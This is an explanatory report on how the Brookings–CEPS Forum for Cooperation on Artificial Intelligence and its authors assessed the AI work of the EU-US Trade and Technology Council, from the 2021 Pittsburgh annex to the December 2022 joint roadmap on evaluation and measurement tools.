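# The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence on the AI work of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council

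## The forum, the council and the AI agreement of September 2021

The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a standing dialogue on AI policy among officials of seven governments and experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, both think tanks, run it. It began as a transatlantic project, and the compatibility of European and American AI policy has remained one of its subjects. In 2021 the European Union set out to regulate AI by law while the US government was drafting voluntary guidance, so a company selling the same system in both markets faced different expectations in each. That September, the EU and the US began to discuss AI in a new body, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC).

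### The forum

Brookings and CEPS founded the forum in 2019. Its first members were Canada, the EU, the UK and the US. Australia, Japan and Singapore joined later. The seven produce almost half of the world's GDP, according to the forum's first progress report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). The forum's roundtables started in June 2020, and CEPS counted nine by October 2021 in *FCAI publishes progress report* (2021). Brookings's list of roundtables had reached number 29 by March 2026, with about four a year since 2023.

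Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Andrea Renda led the forum in its early years, and Forum Europe's conference notice, *International AI Summit 2023*, names them as the forum's founders. Kerry, of Brookings, had been general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce, where he led the Obama administration's work on consumer privacy. Meltzer, also of Brookings, had been an Australian diplomat and trade negotiator. Renda headed the CEPS unit on regulation and the digital economy. Brookings now lists Kerry, Renda and Elham Tabassi as the co-leaders, but Meltzer spoke on the forum's behalf at a 2025 conference, according to Forum Europe's *Reflect on the International AI Summit 2025*.

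Tabassi came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which is part of the Commerce Department. According to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*, she started there in 1999 as a bench scientist and left as chief AI advisor, a title the U.S. Department of Commerce also used for her. While there, she was the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, one of the two systems that the TTC's AI work was meant to bring closer together. She took up her post at Brookings on 10 March 2025, according to Brookings (2025), so she was not involved in what the forum wrote about the council in 2021 and 2022. Her earlier job is relevant to anything the forum has published under her co-leadership.

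In the 2021 report, Kerry and his co-authors disclose that Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Apple, Deloitte, Facebook, Google, IBM, McKinsey, Microsoft, MasterCard and Salesforce, and from the US State Department, the National Science Foundation, the University of Pennsylvania and the World Bank. Facebook, Google and Microsoft are also donor members of CEPS. The donors support the two institutions as a whole, and the authors state that no donation influenced their findings. Still, several of the companies sell the systems that an AI law would regulate, and the Secretary of State co-chaired the TTC.

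The views of the officials who attend are much harder to establish because the roundtables are closed. For each one, Brookings publishes a date, a title and a short paragraph that names no one, and the public record contains no votes or joint statements. On 7 December 2022, the forum met two days after a ministerial meeting of the TTC. According to the summary, the group reviewed the year's developments in international AI cooperation, "such as the G7, GPAI, and TTC" (GPAI is the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative). The summary gives no further detail. Outsiders cannot tell whether the European and American participants thought the council was doing well, or whether they agreed with each other.

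The longer publications carry their authors' names. Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, the project's home page, describes many of the ideas from the dialogues as "reflected" in the forum's reports and blogs, which leaves open whose ideas they were and who objected. The 2021 report draws on the roundtables and on interviews with participants, but its five authors present the conclusions as their own and tell readers not to attribute them to Brookings, CEPS or the EU. A judgement on the council in such a paper therefore belongs to Kerry, Meltzer, Renda or whoever else signed it, not to the seven governments.

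### The Trade and Technology Council

The European Commission came up with the idea of the council. In *A new EU-US agenda for global change* (2020), published a month after Joe Biden won the US presidential election, it proposed a body to reduce trade barriers and develop compatible standards and rules for new technologies. The Commission argued that as tariffs fall, access to a market comes to depend on who writes the standards and regulations and who can comply with them. It added that when the EU and the US agree, the rest of the world usually follows. In the same paper, the Commission also proposed something more ambitious, a separate "Transatlantic AI Agreement" that would serve as a blueprint for regional and global standards.

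Biden and the EU's leaders set up the council at a summit on 15 June 2021. By then, the AI agreement was no longer part of the plan. In its paragraphs on the council, the White House's *U.S.-European Union Summit Statement* (2021) mentions AI only as one subject, alongside the Internet of Things, for a working group on technology standards.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) attributes the council to Biden's promise to repair relations with Europe after the first Trump administration. Another reason was competition with China, the one given in the headline of the South China Morning Post's report, Bermingham's *EU, US launch trade, technology council to outcompete China*. The two sides also wanted to move past their failed attempt to negotiate a large trade treaty, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership. Fahey's *Legal Convergence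 Through Soft Law?* (2024) interprets the council as a deliberate move away from regulatory cooperation and towards shared global challenges. This is only partly right for AI, because the leaders' own list of goals in June 2021 included cooperation on regulatory policy and, "where possible, convergence".

The council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis chaired it for the European Commission, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai for the United States. Ten working groups of officials under them covered matters from semiconductor supply chains to export controls. According to the Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), two of these groups were to work on AI. The technology standards group was to coordinate positions on AI standards,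 and the group on the misuse of technology was to deal with social scoring and collaborate on projects for trustworthy AI, meaning AI with qualities such as accuracy, safety, fairness and respect for privacy.

Nothing the council agreed was legally binding. Both in June and in Pittsburgh the two sides wrote that its work was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either, so each kept full freedom to make its own rules. The EU concludes binding international agreements under Article 218 of its Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs their negotiation, signature and termination. Fahey places the TTC outside that procedure and calls it a vehicle of "soft law", that is, of commitments without legal force. The EU's own paperwork fits her reading. In 2022 the Commission sent a later TTC statement to the member states under the procedure for "non-binding instruments",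 as the Council of the EU's *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows. (The Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers sit, is a different body from the TTC.)

The European Parliament had no formal part in the council, as Fahey points out elsewhere, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the US Congress had no formal role in approving the council's results. The service also asks whether results that Congress has not written into US law can last or be enforced. Schneider-Petsinger (2022), in *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, a briefing for the London institute Chatham House, observes that the council's scope excluded contentious issues.

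This left the council little room to act on AI. The Commission had proposed an AI law, but only the Parliament and the member states could pass it, and the American chairs could not promise a law that Congress had not written. The five chairs could offer each other only discussions, shared methods and joint studies.

### A law and a voluntary framework

The Commission proposed the law, the EU AI Act, in April 2021. It takes a risk-based approach, in which the requirements for an AI system increase with the harm it could do. The proposal had four tiers. The first banned a short list of practices, including social scoring by public authorities. The second covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which a company could put on the market only after meeting requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The third required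 disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine or looking at a synthetic image. The fourth covered everything else, such as spam filters, and imposed no new obligations.

The American counterpart was a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress had used a defence act for 2021 to instruct NIST to write it, as TIME's *Elham Tabassi* recounts, and NIST issued the final version in January 2023. The framework sorts an organisation's work under four headings: govern (decide who is responsible), map (find out where a system could do harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (act on the results). It does not ban any uses of AI or assign them to legal tiers, and companies can choose how much of it to follow, if any.

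Neither text sets out the technical details. A law can require a recruitment system to be accurate without specifying how to measure accuracy, on which data, or how many errors are too many. Technical standards, which are agreed specifications and test methods, provide these details. Committees of experts write them in international bodies such as ISO, IEC and IEEE, or for Europe in CEN and CENELEC. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but under the EU proposal a company that followed an officially recognised European standard would be presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, which is a strong reason to follow it.

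Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking whether a product meets the requirements. For most high-risk uses under the proposal, the company could check the design, documentation and quality controls itself. For others, such as AI inside many medical devices, an independent body had to examine the system before it could go on sale.

A firm that sells the same recruitment software in Chicago and Milan might test it for bias by a method that fits NIST's guidance. If those results count as evidence under the European rules, the firm tests only once, and the two systems are interoperable for its purposes. If the definitions of bias differ, or the European standard prescribes another method, it must test again, and a small firm may decide not to sell in one of the markets. The EU and the US had solved this problem before for certain goods. Fahey cites a 1998 mutual recognition agreement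 that covers products including telecommunications equipment, recreational craft and medical devices. Under such agreements, one side accepts assessments by approved bodies on the other side. AI was harder because mutual recognition needs legal requirements on both sides, and the US had only unfinished guidance.

### The Pittsburgh statement on AI

The AI agreement of September 2021 is Annex III of the Pittsburgh statement and is less than two pages long. In its central sentence on regulation, the two sides agree that rules for AI should be based on the risk of each use and proportionate to that risk. Both sides could sign this without changing anything, since a law with tiers and a voluntary framework can both be described as proportionate to risk. In the next two paragraphs, the United States "notes" the Commission's proposal and the EU "notes" NIST's work on its framework, but neither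 commits to adjusting its own system to the other's. The annex does not mention conformity assessment, on which the Commission had wanted to reopen negotiations in 2020.

The Commission's earlier draft, which was circulating among the member states on 15 September 2021, two weeks before the meeting, went further. It survives in the Council of the EU's *Trade and Technology Council WG1*. In the draft, the two sides "agree on a risk-based approach to AI" and on common principles for developing and using AI in both jurisdictions. It lists seven principles, from human oversight to accountability, which match the seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines from the Commission's own expert group. Under the draft, the two sides would also work on a common toolkit to measure and evaluate biometric identification, including facial recognition.

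The agreement reached in Pittsburgh no longer included the toolkit. In place of the seven principles, the two sides wrote that they would "seek to develop a mutual understanding" of the principles behind trustworthy AI, and they fell back on the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which both had already endorsed. No public document shows who asked for the changes, but they moved the agreement away from specifically European commitments and towards ones that required no concessions from either side.

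The language is firmer on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour with consequences for how the state treats them. The two sides opposed "rights-violating systems of social scoring" and voiced significant concerns that authoritarian governments were piloting such systems for social control at scale. They saw these systems as a means to silence speech, punish peaceful assembly and reinforce unlawful surveillance. However, the adjective "rights-violating" limits this opposition to systems that violate rights, and the text contains no promise to ban anything at home.

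The practical part of the annex consists of three projects, with different verbs for what the two sides would do. They intended to "jointly undertake" an economic study of AI's effect on employment, wages and the spread of job opportunities, the only one of the three projects with a definite product.

The EU and the US intended to "explore cooperation" on AI technologies that enhance privacy protections, part of a wider family usually called privacy-enhancing technologies. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to results so that nobody can work out from them whether a given person was in the data. The subject suited the two sides because they had long quarrelled over transfers of personal data. They added that any cooperation must fully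 comply with the rules of each.

On trustworthy AI, the EU and the US intended only to "discuss" tools for measuring and evaluating whether a system meets technical requirements, such as accuracy and the reduction of bias. This was the weakest verb of the three, and the White House's press summary, *U.S.-EU Establish Common Principles to Update the Rules for the 21st Century* (2021), mentions the privacy work and the labour study but omits this item. Yet the two systems could most easily agree on measurement, because a European company under a legal duty and an American one following NIST's advice both need to know how to test for bias. The item later grew into the joint roadmap of December 2022.

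## What the forum's authors asked of cooperation, October 2021 to May 2022

In the forum's first progress report, published in October 2021 shortly after the Pittsburgh meeting, Kerry and colleagues made fifteen recommendations for bringing AI policies closer together. Three of the five authors continued to work on the subject over the next seven months. Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow who had studied European digital policy in Berlin and Brussels, thought Washington was already moving towards the EU's position. Meltzer saw differences that the shared vocabulary concealed, and Renda doubted that the EU could set the world's rules alone.

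### What diverging rules cost

When two governments set different requirements for the same kind of AI system, a company may have to build a separate model for each market. It may also have to collect and store its data in different ways, which makes the data less useful for other purposes. Kerry and colleagues expected these differences to hurt firms that make one specialised component and license it to others. They imagined a product combining a language model from Canada, a video-analysis algorithm from Japan and network analysis from France. A market for such parts works only if each part is acceptable wherever the finished product is sold.

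The forum's authors argue that small firms suffer most because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to deal with each set of rules. As evidence, they point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) appears to have hurt the advertising revenue of Google and Facebook less than that of smaller advertising companies. But this example concerns the burden of a single demanding law, and the GDPR might have had the same effect if it had applied worldwide.

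To show the size of the cost, Kerry and his co-authors cited a 2018 estimate that regulatory divergence costs the financial industry around US$780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 per cent of turnover. They credited it to the OECD, but their own endnote cites the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, a group that represents companies in the OECD's discussions. The two bodies had surveyed more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at large financial institutions, according to IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018). IFAC called the total "conservatively inferred", as Public Finance Focus' *IFAC blasts $780bn cost of uneven rules* (2018) reported, so it is an extrapolation, not a measurement. Kerry and his co-authors also credited the OECD with the claim that smaller institutions bear more of the cost, but it comes from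 the same survey, as a summary by IFAC (2018) for the G20 confirms.

The survey respondents run the departments that pay for compliance, in an industry that has been subject to detailed national rules for decades. Their answers make it plausible that regulatory divergence is expensive, but include no estimate of its cost for AI, which had almost no laws specific to it in 2021.

The forum's authors also made an argument that does not depend on a cost estimate, which is that compatible rules would improve oversight. This gives supporters of strict regulation their own reason to want such rules. If rules differ widely, companies can move to the most lenient country, and governments can compete for investment by loosening their requirements. Engler later added that several governments enforcing similar rules are more likely to catch the worst offenders. Common priorities also lead academics and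 campaigners on both continents to work on the same problems.

### Why they stopped short of a single rulebook

Kerry and colleagues wanted countries to agree on basic principles and compete over the best way to apply them, rather than all apply the same rules. They wrote that countries legitimately differ in their legal traditions, economies and strategic priorities. Some check products before sale, while others rely more on enforcement and lawsuits after something goes wrong. The authors also saw a benefit in keeping some differences, because governments can learn from each other's experience.

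There are many options between separate rules and identical ones. The forum's authors reproduced an OECD list that runs from exchanging information to harmonisation through supranational institutions such as the EU's. The use of international standards, mutual recognition and regulatory clauses in trade agreements fall in between. The authors placed the forum itself at the lightest end.

The forum's authors expected AI to allow closer integration than most fields because few governments had yet written AI laws. Data protection had shown how hard cooperation could be once laws were in place. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries without equivalent protection, and the US has no comprehensive federal privacy law for business. The two sides therefore negotiated Safe Harbor in 2000 and Privacy Shield in 2016, under which American companies promised to follow European principles.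 In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield because US intelligence agencies could gain access to the data and Europeans had no guaranteed redress in American courts. When the progress report appeared, officials were negotiating a third arrangement.

### The recommendations

Most of the fifteen recommendations bear on EU-US work, although the authors addressed them to all seven governments. One was to agree on a definition of AI, since the definition determines which products a rule covers. The Commission's draft law covered software that was developed with techniques on an attached list and that produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. An American defence act for 2019 defined AI to include systems "designed to think or act like a human", so a program could meet only one of the two definitions. Kerry and colleagues recommended a broad definition that did not depend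 on any particular technique, because companies could evade a narrow one more easily. They thought that governments could agree on it soon, but that this would become much harder once the EU had passed its law.

Governments also had to work out what a risk-based approach meant. They needed to decide which risks to count, whether to sort AI systems into classes and who should assess them. The authors expected a common classification to take longer than general agreement on the approach. They suggested a public table in the meantime, showing how each country classified each use of AI. A developer could consult it before designing a product, even if the countries never agreed.

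The authors proposed "redlines", uses of AI that would be off limits everywhere. They suggested starting with a short list, for instance general social scoring by governments, and adding to it as agreement grew. This went further than the Pittsburgh statement, in which neither side promised to ban anything.

The authors wanted regulatory cooperation to start in health care, transport and finance, where specialised agencies already existed. Rules differed even in these sectors. For example, the US sorted medical devices into three classes and the EU into four. The authors also proposed that governments share the results of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could suspend certain requirements for up to two years during a trial, whereas the draft AI Act provided for strictly supervised trials before a system's release.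 The authors wanted governments to start by keeping a joint record of such experiments. Later, if governments aligned their criteria, a developer might complete a trial in one country and use the result in the others.

The recommendation on accountability followed similar reasoning. If auditors in different countries used compatible methods, companies could buy audits on an international market, and one country's regulator could understand an audit from another. The authors stressed that checks had to continue after release, because a system that learns from new data can develop faults it did not have when approved.

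The forum's authors argued that the US had weakened its case for the free flow of data by having no general privacy law, and that European regulators had interpreted the GDPR so narrowly that it obstructed research. They cited a joint report by three networks of European academies, which found "no workable mechanism" for sharing health data with public researchers outside Europe. They recommended that governments study how data rules affect AI research. They also recommended funding for privacy-enhancing technologies such as homomorphic encryption, which lets researchers run calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The US Census Bureau had already used another such technology, differential privacy, in the 2020 census, but the authors conceded that many of these methods were cumbersome and needed a great deal of computing power.

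The forum's authors recommended developing technical standards in steps. Committees would first agree on terms and definitions, then on risk management, and only later on standards for particular applications, once people had enough experience of using them. The authors also wanted to close a gap in trade law. A World Trade Organization agreement requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, but it applies only to goods. It would cover a robot, but not recruitment software offered as an online service. The authors suggested extending the obligation to services, beginning with agreements between a few countries. The TTC could discuss such a rule but not adopt it.

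The most ambitious proposal was for joint research on a global problem such as climate change or disease, modeled on the CERN physics laboratory. The authors hoped that running a shared project would also make the governments settle practical questions about data, risk and ethics that they could otherwise debate indefinitely. The idea echoed a complaint by an unnamed participant at one of the forum's closed roundtables that people in international discussions talk a lot about cooperation but need to show some.

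The report mentions the TTC only four times, always in passing. Two mentions are in descriptions of European and American policy. In a third, the authors commend the council for dealing with related technologies as well as AI, though only "in part". In the last, they suggest that the forum's future discussion of an AI trade agreement could build on the council's work. They do not assess the AI agreement the council had just reached.

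### Engler's case for acting early

Engler took up the council directly on 1 February 2022, in Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*. His main evidence was a series of steps by American agencies:

- The Federal Trade Commission had started to write rules and had made clear that it considered AI discrimination and fraud part of its job.
- The housing department had begun to reverse a Trump-era rule that in effect protected housing algorithms from discrimination claims.
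- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had announced an initiative to enforce workplace protections where employers use AI.
- Five financial regulators were examining how banks and other institutions use AI, including in lending.
- NIST was drafting its risk management framework.

He wrote that together these steps covered much of what the EU called high-risk AI. He thought the US might even end up ahead in practice, since the AI Act could take years to have an effect. Most of the large fines under the GDPR, including €746 million for Amazon and €225 million for WhatsApp, had come roughly four years after the EU passed it.

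Engler concluded that governments should prevent conflicts between AI rules while the rules were still in draft, and that the TTC should take on this task. A 2009 analysis had found thousands of regulatory differences and other non-tariff barriers between the EU and the US, and later attempts to remove them had, in his words, "gone quite poorly". AI rules were likely to contain technical definitions and even mathematical formulas, which would give the two sides many new points to disagree on in good faith.

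Engler proposed that each side give one office the job of coordinating AI regulation with other countries, and named the Commission's trade department and the US Department of Commerce as candidates. The office would advise other agencies on how to avoid rules that conflicted with the other side's. For example, an American agency planning a test for biased hiring software could learn, before either test was finished, that a European committee was working on a different one. Engler also wanted more contact between NIST and the European standards bodies. If these steps went well, the two sides could move on to joint sandboxes and common criteria for audits.

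The proposal required few resources and no new treaty, but the coordinators would have had little power. They could have warned an agency about a conflict but not made it change course, and they would have had no say over amendments in the European Parliament.

Engler also reported that officials at the Pittsburgh meeting were optimistic, citing a consensus on the risk-based approach and on prohibiting extreme forms of social scoring, but the text they had signed was weaker than the consensus they described. The German foreign-policy institute SWP gave a more mixed account of the meeting, finding a shared commitment to democratic technology but differing ideas on how to regulate digital markets and their largest companies.

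### What "risk-based" left unsettled

In *The European Union AI Act*, a May 2022 policy brief that drew on the forum's discussions, Meltzer and Tielemans (2022) agreed that many governments supported risk-based regulation. But they expected differences to appear when governments moved from this general commitment to assessing actual systems.

One difference was that the EU's draft sorted AI into four tiers with legal consequences, while the US might not adopt tiers at all. Another was that American policy required an assessor to consider how far an AI system improved on existing risks, which the EU draft did not explicitly address. If a diagnostic program missed five tumours in a hundred and doctors working alone missed eight, an American assessor would count the three extra detections in the program's favour. Under the European draft, the program would have to meet the requirements for high-risk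 systems regardless of the doctors' record. Both assessments are risk-based, but they could lead to different decisions about the same product.

Meltzer had also worked on the 2021 report, which raised the same question. The brief was more specific about the likely sources of trouble, and standards were a major one. Since following a European standard would count as meeting the draft law's requirements, companies everywhere had reason to design for it. Meltzer and Tielemans wanted the EU to balance this "Euro-centric" system against the need for standards that work globally.

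They also saw a problem in the EU's plan for checking compliance, because national authorities differed in their capacity to supervise companies that assessed their own high-risk systems. Uneven enforcement within the EU would make it harder to negotiate mutual recognition with other countries, which would have to trust the results. The European Parliament had not settled the matter. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, doubted that self-assessment protected people well enough, while the other, Dragoș Tudorache, worried about the burden on companies.

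Meltzer and Tielemans mentioned the TTC in one sentence, as a sign of "potential" for further alignment, and linked to Engler's article. They put more weight on the EU's own lawmaking, because foreign governments had a chance to influence the draft while the Parliament and the member states were still amending it.

### Renda on the limits of European rules

The EU could have dismissed such concerns if it expected other countries to follow its law anyway, through the "Brussels effect". Engler explained this effect in a June 2022 companion piece for Brookings, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Companies that want to sell to the EU's 450 million consumers often adopt its rules worldwide, as many websites did with cookie consent requests. Foreign governments may then copy the rules into their own law.

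Renda had examined this idea in March 2022 in *Beyond the Brussels Effect*, a paper for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a centre-left European think tank. According to FEPS's summary in *Leveraging digital regulation for Strategic Autonomy* (2022), he concluded that the Brussels effect exists, but that people exaggerate it in public debate and it could gradually weaken. He also concluded that making rules on its own would not remain a workable strategy for the EU, which would keep its leading role only if it built coalitions.

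This gave the EU a selfish reason to take bodies like the TTC seriously, because if its market power was declining, it had more to gain from an agreement now than later. But Renda set another condition, that the EU have a "self-standing, semi-open technology stack", meaning its own layers of digital technology, from infrastructure to software. That would presumably reduce its dependence on American suppliers. In the 2021 report, he and his co-authors had warned that policies for digital sovereignty could lead to restrictions on data and discrimination against foreign investors. A "semi-open" stack might avoid the worst of this, but self-reliance and cooperation were hard to combine, because a Europe that bought less American technology would be a less attractive partner for Washington.

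### How much depended on one administration

Engler's evidence of an American shift came almost entirely from the executive branch and the regulatory commissions. Besides the agency actions, his Brookings article cites President Biden's 2021 order on competition, the White House science office's call for an AI Bill of Rights and the appointment of several critics of the AI industry to government posts. The only legislation he discussed was a Senate bill on researchers' access to platform data, which had just been introduced. Congress had ordered NIST's framework, but companies did not have to follow it.

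A later president could undo much of this without Congress. In one example from Engler's list, the housing department was reversing a rule from the previous administration, and the next administration could reverse the new rule in the same way. The laws against discrimination and fraud would stay in force, but new appointees could apply them to AI less often. In 2021, Kerry and colleagues had described the American approach as "evolving and not yet fixed in one law". They also found that three successive administrations had supported international engagement on AI. That support was a reason to expect the talks to continue, but it was little guide to the rules that American agencies would bring to them. The Trump administration's 2020 guidance to agencies, for example, had endorsed cooperation with other countries and explicitly rejected a precautionary approach.

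The gap persisted while Biden was still in office. On 3 January 2025, the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* described the US as taking a "deliberately different approach" from the EU on AI. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a harsher mood in Washington, where Brussels came to look like a hostile regulator of American companies. Engler had been right that American agencies were becoming more active, but without legislation their work did not amount to a counterpart to the AI Act.

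The technical proposals depended less on American politics. The two sides could compare definitions, test methods and standards whether or not the US ever regulated AI, and companies could use the results under either a voluntary framework or a law. But NIST would do much of the American work, so that work would still depend on the administration in charge of NIST.

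## The joint roadmap of December 2022 and how it was judged

In Pittsburgh, the EU and the US had promised only to "discuss" the measurement of trustworthy AI. In May 2022 they announced that they would write a joint roadmap on the subject, and they issued it at the council's third ministerial meeting, outside Washington, on 5 December. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is dated 1 December and has seven pages, plus a four-page appendix describing each side's policies. It is a work programme and contains no rules for companies.

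### Terms, standards and a public hub

The work starts with vocabulary, because people who mean different things by "bias" or "risk" cannot easily compare their test results. The two sides plan to record how their main policy documents and the international standards use such terms, and then develop shared definitions. Their appendix shows how usage differs. NIST's draft framework defined risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences, good or bad. The proposed AI Act classified systems by their intended purpose and by the severity and probability of possible harm. The vocabulary work later produced a glossary, which reached a second edition with the European Commission's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

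The EU and the US aim to use international technical standards, "as appropriate", as the basis for regulations, conformity assessment and regional standards. They cite the principles of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which Kerry and colleagues had wanted to extend from goods to services. The roadmap does not limit this aim to goods, so it also covers software offered online, but it creates no legal obligation. The two sides want to begin with standards on trustworthiness, bias and risk management. They would also look for gaps and cooperate on the research that has to come before a standard. For example, a committee cannot standardise a test of how well a system explains its decisions until researchers have some agreement on what a good explanation is.

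The hub would be a free online collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness and managing risk. Experts would agree on criteria for including a method, then add entries and keep them up to date. A company checking a recruitment tool for bias might look up a suitable metric, such as the gap between the shares of male and female applicants the tool recommends, and learn how to calculate it. The two sides also plan studies of the tools that companies, universities and others have already developed, for particular industries and for general use.

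### Tracking risks and testing for them

The roadmap includes a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based partly on data about incidents in which AI has caused harm. A draft of 7 November 2022, preserved in a document of the Council of the EU, proposed a "catalog" of risks and did not mention incidents. The incident data in the final version would let the experts check their list against actual events. They would add risks as people found new uses for AI, including risks that arise only when several systems interact, and would later try to forecast others.

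The two sides also want interoperable tests, so that an evaluation makes sense on both sides of the Atlantic. They stress that accuracy alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable, because the harm it may do depends on where people use it. The White House workforce study released at the same meeting, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces* (2022), contains an example. Lambrecht and Tucker found in 2019 that an algorithm showed advertisements for careers in science and engineering disproportionately to men, although the advertisements were meant to be gender-neutral. The algorithm was minimising cost, and young women cost more to reach, so a test of how cheaply it reached readers would not have revealed the problem.

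According to the roadmap, such evaluations "can be used for compliance tests". This could save companies a lot of money if regulators on both sides accepted the same results, but neither side promises to do so. The November draft also listed shared testbeds (facilities for trying out systems) as a long-term aim. The final text keeps the benchmarks and evaluations but drops the testbeds.

Three expert groups would do the work: one on terminology, one on standards and tools, and one on monitoring and measuring risks. In the short term, each would write a work plan and consult outside experts. The groups would also compare existing terms, survey the standards, set criteria for the hub and choose methods for tracking and testing. The long-term aims included agreed definitions, a working hub, joint support for particular standards and a set of benchmarks.

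### What the roadmap leaves open

In the roadmap, the EU and the US list three matters on which they "may have different views": who has to assess the risks, whether anyone should be legally responsible for setting up a risk management system, and how to balance binding and voluntary measures. These are the main differences between the AI Act and the NIST framework. A company could therefore use every tool in the hub and still not know from the roadmap whether it or its supplier had a legal duty to test the product.

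The Council of the European Union's *Draft joint statement for EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022), in a version of 25 November, lists the balance between binding and voluntary measures, which was not on the list on 7 November. Officials also marked wording that was still in dispute. The two sides had agreed to cooperate on standards without prejudice to their legal systems. The US wanted to narrow this reservation by adding "in relation to standardisation", but the final text omits these words. The EU wanted to state that the hub would not prejudge either side's "regulatory" activities, and the final text includes that word. These edits are small, but both suited the EU, which was writing a law.

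The roadmap describes its aims as "short-term" or "long-term" but gives no dates or budget and does not divide tasks between particular agencies. By contrast, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), issued at the same meeting, calls for a common standard for charging heavy electric vehicles by 2024 at the latest. AI standards were less mature, which may explain the difference, but the lack of dates made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the expert groups were falling behind.

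Companies had hoped for more. In late November, Vestager had said that they should eventually be able to comply with both systems using a "single set of tools", according to Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022). The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted common testing standards to lead to mutual recognition. The joint statement's passage on mutual recognition deals with products such as marine equipment, medicines and machinery, not AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, welcomed the roadmap but told Science|Business that its aims for standards "lack concreteness". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington think tank, objected that a roadmap does not in itself protect human rights. Better measurement can show that a facial recognition system makes too many errors, but governments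 still have to decide whether the police may use an accurate one.

The forum's closed dialogue of 7 December is of little help in judging the roadmap. It dealt mainly with general-purpose AI and AI value chains, in which several companies each contribute part of a product. The participants also discussed progress on the recommendations in the forum's interim report. The three-sentence summary from Brookings names the TTC only in a list of the year's developments and does not mention the roadmap, so it is unknown whether the officials discussed it.

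### Engler's verdict

In his own assessment, Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* (April 2023), Engler counted the three AI projects from Pittsburgh among the council's most concrete results. He called the roadmap's activities "sensible first steps" towards alignment but added that "they do not commit to much beyond that". He considered common terminology a precondition for aligning policy, and he valued the hub because governments cannot put shared principles into practice without knowing which tools and metrics exist. He was comparing the projects with the rest of the council's work, and most of what he praised was still at the planning stage.

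The privacy project had become a pilot to assess privacy-enhancing technologies and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones) in health and medicine. Engler thought such technologies promising because researchers had already used them to study sensitive data, for instance in medical imaging. He also reported without criticism the workforce study's recommendations to retrain displaced workers, encourage AI that benefits labour markets, and give regulators the means to check hiring and management software. But he had a connection to the study, in which the White House and the Commission quote him on "algorithmic creep", the spread of algorithms through every stage of hiring, and cite his research on audits. *A high-level view of the impact of AI on the workforce*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, is more reserved. It calls the recommendations sensible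 "as far as they go" and points out that the study mentions the AI Act only in passing.

### Shared principles and different rules

Engler compared the AI Act with the NIST framework and with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the White House had issued in October 2022. He found "near perfect overlap" in their principles. With minor variations, all three call for accuracy, safety, security, non-discrimination, transparency, explainability and privacy. But he found far more divergence than convergence in the rules that would put these principles into effect. He compared eight kinds of application and listed no American policy for four of them.

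| Application | EU policy, including draft laws | US policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on hiring, education and finance | High-risk duties; a human role in significant decisions | Patchwork oversight by agencies |
| AI in consumer products | New AI standards within existing product law | Steps by individual agencies |
| Chatbots | Duty to disclose that the user is dealing with AI | No entry |
| Social media feeds and moderation | Transparency duties; access for researchers | No entry |
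| Ranking of products on shopping sites | Limits on platforms favouring their own products | No entry |
| Generative AI | Quality and risk management duties under discussion | No entry |
| Facial recognition | Restrictions on use; fines under data protection law | NIST tests of accuracy and fairness |
| Targeted advertising | Ban on targeting children; limits on profiling | Individual lawsuits and penalties |

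American law can still apply where an entry is empty. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a company that makes false claims about a chatbot. But the US had no policy designed for that kind of system, and a shared metric could not create one.

Most major agencies had also failed to write the plans for regulating AI required by a 2019 executive order from President Trump and the guidance that followed it. Stanford researchers found in December 2022 that only five of 41 had done so: the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Agency for International Development. Engler considered even this count generous, because only the health department had written a thorough plan, which identified 12 statutes that gave it authority over AI. Without similar plans from the other agencies, officials could not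 tell where American powers matched the duties in the AI Act and where they fell short.

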